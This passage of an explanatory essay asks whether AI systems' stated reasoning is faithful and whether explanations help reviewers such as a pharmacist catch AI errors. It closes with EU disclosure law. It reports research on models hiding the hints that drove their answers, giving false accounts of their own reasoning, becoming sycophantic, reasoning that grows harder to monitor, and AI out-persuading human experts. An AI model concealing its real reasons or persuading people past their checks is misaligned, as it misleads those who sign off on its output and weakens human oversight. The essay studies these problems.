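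The pharmacist may not see the reasoning, because some products show users only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where the same models had given the hinted wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 such answers, and none of them contained a word related to the hint. Searching for words is crude, because "source" or "consistent" can appear for other reasons and the search misses paraphrases. Still, a hospital that wants to know what influenced a dose should ask for access to the reasoning text as well as the summary users see.

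### Whether the hint test is too strict

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network makes a vast number of calculations in parallel, and a few paragraphs have to leave most of them out. An explanation could therefore omit the hint and still be right about everything it mentions.

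At least 80% of the explanations from three small models failed the hint test. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in these failed explanations with three dots, the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many of the settings tested, so text that never mentioned the hint had still influenced the answer. They also trained the models to forget single steps of their reasoning. For one model, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

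In another experiment, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% in groups of 16 for one model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many explanations had merely left the hint out. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its explanations would do about as well, if its explanations were independent and all questions were alike:

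1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89.

The pharmacist reads only one explanation rather than 16. Generating more explanations hardly helped when the hints were hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, which by Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning suggests that those explanations really were unfaithful.

They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the test counts only hints that reversed the answer, which makes them decisive. An explanation that omits a decisive factor fails the completeness requirement, even though that requirement allows many omissions. If the system's account mentions the antibiotic but not the ward, everything it says may be true, but it still omits what the pharmacist most needs to know.

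The test has another weakness, which could make models look worse than they are. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so some switches may be unrelated to the hint's content. With four options, a third of random switches would land on the hinted answer. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and counting the switches. The test may also miss problems, because it covers only influences that somebody thought to plant. Nobody at the hospital would plant a hint about the surgical ward unless they already suspected that the ward influenced the model.

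### How a model added 36 and 59

A model can give a false account of its reasoning even when nobody has tried to mislead it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did after adding 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method most people learn: add 6 and 9 to make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method. One part estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60. In parallel, another part worked on the last digits, much as someone might look up in a table that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties, a last digit of 5 means the answer must be 95.

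The carrying account justifies the answer, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is 95, but it leaves out the shortcuts the model used. The account probably resembles the training text, since people who explain addition in writing usually explain carrying. The omission matters when predicting how the model will handle harder sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the account would expect the model to add two 30-digit numbers just as reliably. A combination of estimates and memorised digits may be less reliable for numbers that long.

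Readers can catch some false accounts without looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct length, 13, without correcting the earlier figure. The final answer cannot have come from the steps as written. A pharmacist might notice that a model's reasoning gives the INR as 2.1 in one line and treats it as too high in the next. The account of carrying contains no such contradiction, so readers could discover that it is false only by looking inside the network.

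Statements about how the work is going can be unreliable too. In Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four leading models of 2025 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt. With each action, they also rated their own strain from 1 to 7. A tool described as resetting their processing state had no effect on the task, but after the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Szeider allows that the description may have changed something inside the models that the ratings tracked. Even so, the ratings were no guide to progress, because the task never came any closer to completion.

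### Evidence that explanations contain some truth

A chain of thought could influence an answer more when the model cannot get the answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking reasoning that had led to a right answer, putting an error into one step, deleting everything after it, and making the model continue from there. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, were:

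| Questions | Usual accuracy | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school mathematics, the model nearly always ignored the planted error and still reached the right answer, so the written steps had little effect on the result. They had much more effect on the difficult problems. The comparison is imperfect because the errors planted in the mathematics were of a different kind. But the other two sets received the same kinds of error as each other, and every kind did more damage on the difficult problems.

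This is modest support for reading a system's reasoning in hard cases. The experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one specially trained for reasoning passed on fewer errors. Jia and Mu tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text mentions everything else that affects it. A step about the antibiotic could influence the dose while the ward, which the text never mentions, influences it more. A mistake in the text, such as a misread kidney result, is most likely to reach the patient when the text has the most control over the answer.

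Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to what the pharmacist needs. If an explanation is faithful, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and collected each answer with its explanation. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

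(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, all 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

An explanation might help simply because it is a sensible account of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The difference is evidence that the explanations contain something a well-informed outsider could not supply, but it is small. In every family, other models' explanations achieved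 at least 88% of the score achieved with the models' own, so a good guess at the reasons would have provided most of the benefit.

The average also includes some bad failures. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, with a rate of around 7% for the leading models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would, on principle, take no active measure. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. If 7% of the explanations for 10,000 doses a year were as misleading, about 700 would give the pharmacist a wrong idea of what the system would do for a similar patient.

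When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead about education and occupation than about sex or race, so most of these failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. But the models they tested had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and the results may not hold when a model has one.

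### Training a model to describe itself

Developers can also train a model to describe itself accurately, and Mayne and colleagues cite several studies in which this worked. In the general method described by Pres and colleagues, the model makes a statement about its own behaviour, the developers run the cases that the statement covers, and training rewards the model when the statement matches the results. Suppose a dosing system reports that it cuts the dose by 1 mg whenever a certain antibiotic is on the chart. The developers could run 100 charts with and without the antibiotic and count how often the dose falls by 1 mg. If it does so on only 60 charts, the statement is wrong for the other 40.

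Developers can then train the model to change its statement or its doses. A more accurate statement helps the pharmacist straight away, but changing the doses helps only if the stated rule is medically sound. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made a model more likely to agree with its users.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who train models to pass hint tests may get models that mention hints without describing their other reasons any better. Ordinary training can instead produce models that don't mention hints, because rewarding only right answers does not encourage a model to disclose how it found them. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more often, the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model had become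 harder to monitor.

### Checking an account against the network

A more direct check is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared in the network. When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first pattern had not stood for Texas, the swap probably would not have changed the answer this way.

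Engineers could test the dosing system's account in the same way. They would look for patterns in the network associated with the antibiotic and the surgical ward, and suppress each in turn. If the dose rose only when they suppressed the pattern for the ward, the account citing the antibiotic would be false. They could learn much the same by editing the chart, but only if they thought to change the ward. A trace of the network might lead them to it.

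This check has serious limits at present. To make the patterns visible, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network that imitates the original, but the substitute may reach the same outputs by a different route. Changing the original network and watching its output makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. People or programs also have to name the patterns, and a pattern named "antibiotic" may respond to something that usually goes with antibiotics, such as an infection. Tracing a single answer takes so much human work that no hospital could do it for 40 doses a day.

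In 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that needs fewer resources, natural language autoencoders, which turn a network's internal activity into English. It uses two altered copies of the network. One receives the activity at a certain point in the network, a long list of numbers, and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

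Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. The description only has to identify the state, as "the house with the blue door" can identify a house without including anything about who lives there. Suppose that in the training data, nearly every patient in the surgical ward was taking the antibiotic. The first copy might learn to write "interacting antibiotic" whenever the network was responding to the ward. The second copy could reconstruct the numbers well from those words, because the ward and the antibiotic nearly always appeared together. Both copies would be rewarded even though the explanation the engineers read was false.

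The objection is sound, but Anthropic went beyond reconstruction and tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. When a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word in the description to "mouse". They then altered the model's activity using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activity affects the output, but not that the activity is a plan or a belief, as the descriptions tend to call it. That distinction matters less to the pharmacist than whether the right cause has been found. In another case, the descriptions referred to an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty translations in the training data. Such descriptions can help engineers decide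 where to look, but someone has to confirm the findings before anyone relies on them to sign.

### What a false account costs the person who signs

A false account of a model's reasoning does not reliably indicate a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models' answers depended on earlier text that their reasoning did not present as support. On mathematics and multi-step questions, models were less certain of their answers when this hidden dependence was greater. But the dependence had only a weak or inconsistent connection with whether the answers were right. The pharmacist therefore has to consider how a false account would harm her whether the answer is right or wrong.

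If the dose is right, a false account does this patient no immediate harm, and the pharmacist can still justify the dose from the chart. But because she believes the account, she expects the system to raise the dose again when the antibiotic course ends. If the patient is still in the surgical ward then, the system may go on proposing 3 mg, and the patient may get a clot.

Someone who has to act on the stated reason can lose more. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who could not have repaid it. The bank tells her that her income is too low, but the system had based the refusal on her address. She may spend a year earning more and then be refused again.

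If the dose is wrong, a false account can hide the evidence of the mistake. Suppose the right dose for a patient on the antibiotic is 4 mg, but the system proposes 3 mg because of the patient's ward. If the system gave the ward as its reason, the pharmacist would reject the dose at once. If it cites the antibiotic instead, she finds it on the chart, sees that the dose does need to be reduced, and may well approve it. A cruder falsehood, such as citing an antibiotic the patient isn't taking, would be safer because the chart would contradict it.

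The false account can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. If a patient gets a clot, the hospital may report that the system overreacts to the antibiotic, and the supplier may weaken that response. The fault with the ward would remain, and patients on the antibiotic in other wards might now get too much warfarin. Until somebody finds that fault, the pharmacist can catch the errors it causes only by working out from the chart how large each cut should be, which takes the time the explanation was supposed to save.

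## Whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 doses and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 200 of the wrong doses but also changes 285 of the 9,500 right ones to wrong ones. Patients then get 585 wrong doses (the 300 she missed and the 285 she introduced), which is 85 more than if she had approved everything unread.

The formula given earlier for the share of doses that are wrong after review, e × (1 − c), assumes that a reviewer never spoils a right dose. If she spoils a share s of the right ones, the share becomes

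e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s.

This reviewer catches 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the right doses. Her review reduces the number of errors only if c ÷ s is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong dose as a right one, but she is only about 13 times as likely. The same reviewer would do a lot of good with a bad system and a lot of harm with a very good one:

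| Doses the system gets wrong | Wrong doses without review | Wrong doses after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 357 |

An explanation could improve these results by persuading her to leave correct doses alone, by helping her notice wrong ones, or both. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

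### Following right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person read 16 reviews, and for each one gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and could then change their own. For half of the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. Everyone earned 12 cents for each right answer.

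| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the system's answer when it was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the system's answer when it was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Own accuracy before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without explanations, people were almost as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. The highlighted words led them to accept more of the right advice, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline. The highlighting did not help people reject wrong advice.

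The system in this experiment was right about 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately chose reviews so that it was right about only half of those that people saw. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 50%, so people lost little by sticking to their own answers. Buijsman uses the 86% figure to present the experiment as a case of people wasting the help of an accurate system, but it is better evidence about whether people can tell good advice from bad than about how much they should trust a system with a good record.

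Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested a fault more like the one with the surgical ward. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice the clinicians received came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

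The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from the ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Advice from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, but the difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could easily be due to chance. The biased model's advice therefore reduced accuracy much more than the ordinary model's advice improved it, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this harm.

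A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) suggests that these results are fairly typical. It found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was largest on decisions, and combinations did better at creating content. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a detectable difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested fixed-purpose classifiers instead of today's language models.

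Most of these teams failed to do better than both the person alone and the system alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) warn in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that beating both isn't enough. A poor pharmacist and a poor system could do better together than either does alone and still give many wrong doses, and a small improvement might not be worth the time it takes.

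### Why people stop checking

Some overreliance comes from people putting in less work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications with AI help. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Buijsman, recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on the applications, made fewer clicks and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Recruiters with the weaker system also improved with practice, while those with the stronger one did not, according to Big Think.

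The reduced effort makes sense for each recruiter. When a system is wrong about 15 applications in 100 instead of 25, the same careful check finds 40% fewer errors for the same work. With a dosing system that is wrong once in 100 doses, even a pharmacist who caught every error would find only about two in a five-day week.

Buijsman reports that experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system, because they thought more independently, but worse with the stronger one. Someone who copied the stronger, 85% system every time would have been right as often as the system was, so the experiment is not simply a warning against accurate systems. Comparing the two groups of recruiters also doesn't show whether a person should have been reviewing the applications at all.

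Buijsman describes a similar problem that appeared when 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4. On a business problem for which the model lacked important context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked without it. The gap was 16% for untrained consultants and 29% for those given a short training session on using the model, perhaps because the training made them more willing to copy the model's answers.

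Evidence is mixed on whether paying people for right answers helps them rely on an AI's advice appropriately. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used the hotel review task with bonuses for right answers, deductions for wrong ones, or bonuses with a time limit. Depending on the conditions, the pressure made people's reliance on the advice more or less appropriate. Explanations sometimes offset the harm.

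There is also some evidence that explanations keep people alert. In an experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Buijsman summarises, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its accuracy later fell, and those who had relied on it most did worst. An explanation may therefore be useful partly because it slows people down, even if it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

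### How people read accuracy and confidence figures

A hospital could instead tell the pharmacist how accurate the model is. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people react to a stated accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing a model's prediction. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and the rest saw no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so only the stated accuracy differed.

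People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was higher, but they adjusted much less than the figures warranted. Buijsman reports that people's final answers matched the model's 81% of the time when the stated accuracy was 95%, and 75% of the time when it was 60%. Many of those answers would have matched the model's anyway. A bonus of 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

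Halfway through the experiment, participants learned how often they and the model had been right. After that, the model's stated accuracy mattered less. In a later experiment, Yin and colleagues set the model's accuracy in the first half at 55%, 80% or 100%, but showed everyone the same predictions in the second half. People followed those predictions more often if they had seen the model do well earlier. They seemed mainly to compare the model's results with their own. That is sensible when people get feedback, but a pharmacist who wrongly approves a dose rarely gets any if the dose does no visible harm.

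An accuracy figure for the whole system can still help people decide individual cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. It measured losses from relying on the system too much or too little overall separately from losses due to relying on it in the wrong cases. People who knew the system's accuracy were better at choosing when to rely on it than people who saw heatmaps of influential words. This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps someone who knows that the system is usually right overrules it only when she is very sure of her own answer.

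Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence in individual predictions affected how accurate people believed it was. But the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions. Even a well-calibrated percentage beside each dose might therefore change the pharmacist's behaviour less than a good or bad experience with the system last month.

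Language models often don't state their confidence as a percentage, so people judge it from the text. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A supplier could make this change without giving a pharmacist, for example, any more reasons for a suggested dose.

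### What changes with language models

A language model's explanation is a readable argument instead of a few highlighted words, and it can include sources. Experiments on classifiers might therefore underestimate both how much it helps people and how well it persuades them to accept a wrong answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment that tested several features of language models' answers separately. Explanations alone made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. As in the hotel review and chest X-ray results, explanations alone did not help people reject errors. The finding about inconsistencies also suggests that a hospital shouldn't want its supplier to remove contradictions from explanations, because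 a pharmacist may need them to spot a wrong answer.

The same paper describes a test of three simple remedies with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. The remedies were a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlighting on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. For example, a warning that leads the pharmacist to reject 50 more wrong doses and 300 more right ones reduces overreliance but harms patients. In some conditions, people also became more confident after relying on the model badly.

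In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions also reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and the cause could run either way, since people may look at the evidence because they already distrust the AI. Still, a hospital that measures success by how many pharmacists read the explanations may be counting pharmacists who no longer check the chart.

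### When explanations helped

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, based on the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, an explanation that made the answer quick to check reduced overreliance. In easy mazes it made little difference, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly themselves. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

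These results support Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make answers easier to verify. They also show why highlighting words in a hotel review helps little. A reader who sees "luxurious" highlighted still can't tell whether the guest stayed at the hotel. For a warfarin dose, a link to the day the antibiotic started would let the pharmacist confirm, without searching the chart, that the patient is taking the antibiotic, but it wouldn't show her whether a cut of 2 mg is the right size. The system could make the size easier to check by showing how the INR changed in similar patients who started the same antibiotic.

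An explanation can also help by being incomplete. Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation and left them to work out the rest. Buijsman counts this among the few experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved overall performance. A dosing system might list the new antibiotic, the last three INR values and the direction of the dose change, then show its own figure only after the pharmacist has decided how large the change should be. She would have to think about the part that is hardest to check, but doing so would take longer than clicking "approve".

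People can also answer before seeing the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think, such as delaying the advice. People followed wrong advice less often than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the versions that most reduced overreliance. A hospital that chose software based on pharmacists' preferences might therefore choose the version that lets the most errors through.

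Answering before seeing the system's answer isn't enough for people to catch its errors. Everyone in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues answered first, but they were right only slightly more than half the time, so they had little basis for deciding who was wrong when the system disagreed with them. A trained pharmacist would usually have a stronger basis for deciding.

Recording a person's initial answer is also useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used data from several earlier experiments, including ones on fake hotel reviews and reviews of beers and books. It found that combining independent judgements from people and AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. If the pharmacist writes down 3 mg before seeing that the system also says 3 mg, her agreement is stronger evidence that the dose is right than if she had seen the system's answer first, because it could not have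 influenced hers.

### Explanation as persuasion

An explanation that makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers works like advocacy. Experiments in which language models are asked to persuade people can indicate how strong this effect could become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

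| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they were more persuasive. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, both compared with an unrelated chat.

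The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information they give. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also had almost no ability to detect inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false was nearly unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

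The study measured paid participants' opinions about policy, whereas a pharmacist checking a dose knows the subject and can open the chart. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, while a dosing system might only have instructions to explain. But the amount of text would cause trouble even for an expert. If the pharmacist needs 30 seconds to check each claim, checking 37 claims takes more than 18 minutes, and she has 12 minutes for the whole dose. Checking 12 claims takes six minutes. Most of the effect on participants' opinions had faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, but the pharmacist will have signed within minutes of reading the explanation.

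Now suppose the system's argument is her only evidence, and she signs whenever it convinces her. The system is wrong about 500 doses in 10,000, though she doesn't know that. If its arguments convince her about 95% of the right doses and 95% of the wrong ones, she signs 9,500 doses, of which 475, or 5%, are wrong. She would have the same error rate if she signed at random. If the supplier makes the arguments more persuasive, so that they convince her 99% of the time in both cases, she feels surer, but 5% of the doses she signs are still wrong. If they convince her about 95% of the right doses but only half of the wrong ones, the share falls to 2.7%.

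So her being convinced by the system's argument is evidence that a dose is right only if she is convinced less often when the dose is wrong. She can find out whether that is true only if somebody compares her decisions with doses that others have established as right or wrong. An argument can still lead her to better evidence, such as a kidney result, but then the result justifies her signature, rather than the argument.

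Telling a pharmacist that an AI's explanation is meant to persuade her would reduce its influence, but possibly in cases where the explanation is correct. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. In that experiment, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, so the warning mostly weakened the effect of accurate information. If the pharmacist becomes suspicious of every explanation, she may catch more errors but also change more doses that were correct.

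The system could also give her an argument for the opposite answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested this with 20 hotel reviews, 8 of which the main model had classified wrongly, and found that seeing such an argument reduced overreliance. For a dose, the system might present the best case for keeping the patient on 5 mg beside its case for 3 mg. She could then compare the two, though a persuasive model can presumably also write a good argument against a correct dose.

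### Do explanations fail, or have people tested poor ones?

Most of these experiments seem to suggest that explanations don't help people catch errors, but Buijsman argues that the methods tested never made the systems understandable. Several of the experiments he cites provide some evidence for this. People who saw explanations were no better than others at predicting what the system would answer next, though they should have been if they had understood it.

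There is good evidence that many people don't understand these explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools that chart what a model has learned. The tools sometimes helped the participants spot missing data. But the participants often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered the output to make no sense. Some made up reasons for the oddities. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. If specialists can't understand an explanation, it isn't surprising that it doesn't help a recruiter or a nurse.

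However, Buijsman's defence has a weakness, because the explanations that worked best did not improve people's understanding of the system. Someone who sees a route drawn through a maze learns whether the route is good, but nothing about how the program found it. These successes support giving people evidence they can check, but not the claim that understanding a model would help in the same way.

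The experiment with biased diagnoses also counts somewhat against Buijsman. The heatmaps could highlight parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, which was a clue to the fault, but the clinicians' accuracy hardly improved. He could fairly reply that they had no training in reading heatmaps and that a plain sentence, such as "this patient's age raised the estimate", might have worked better. The experiment does not show whether he would be right. But even a plain, true sentence would be useless if the pharmacist had stopped reading explanations because the last 200 were fine.

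Researchers could separate the two possibilities by testing the same people twice, first on whether an explanation helps them predict the system's answers for new patients, and then on whether it helps them catch more wrong doses. If people can predict the system well and still approve its mistakes, poor explanations aren't the only problem. This test is more worthwhile now than it used to be, because Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations do help readers predict the models' answers a little. But the readers in that experiment were other language models, so we don't know whether a pharmacist would learn as much.

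A hospital can test its AI system's explanations before the theory is settled. It could mix doses that experts know to be wrong into a practice queue and have some pharmacists review the queue with explanations and others without. It would need about 100 planted errors in each group to detect an increase from 40% to 60% in the share caught. It should also count how many correct doses each group changes to wrong ones, because the reviewer who let 585 wrong doses through had caught 200 errors and might have seemed to be doing well based on that number alone.

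## What would have to be disclosed before a high-stakes decision is delegated

A practice queue can show a hospital how well its pharmacists catch errors, but only the supplier can tell the hospital how the system did in earlier tests, where it has failed and what the last update changed. These facts matter even more if the hospital delegates some doses, letting them take effect without a person deciding each case, because nobody would then open the chart and notice what the supplier left out.

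### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a tested record. The text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering the system's purpose, the accuracy they can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. The instructions must also describe any changes the supplier has planned for the system and explain how to keep and read its logs.

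Article 13 qualifies some of the most useful disclosures. The supplier has to report how well the system performs for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and help users interpret its outputs only "where applicable". The article also doesn't explicitly require the supplier to disclose the number of test cases or an interval around the accuracy figure. A supplier could report 99% accuracy after one error in 100 cases, when the true error rate might be nearly 5%, or after 100 errors in 10,000, when it is unlikely to be above 1.2%.

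Article 13 is one of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The AI Omnibus, the law that postponed them, also weakened a duty that matters to signers. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now only have to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The separate duty to put competent people in charge of overseeing high-risk systems remains.

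The European Commission's *Article 86* lets someone who believes that a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects. The right also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. But it applies only to uses that the Act lists, and not to all of those, so a woman whose bank refuses her a loan could rely on it, but a patient on warfarin probably could not.

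It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. According to the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The right will probably have limited practical effect in any case, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides an equivalent one.

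Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person affected the right to state their point of view, contest the result and have a human step in.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this information must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the ruling, as summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually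 applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the agency claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

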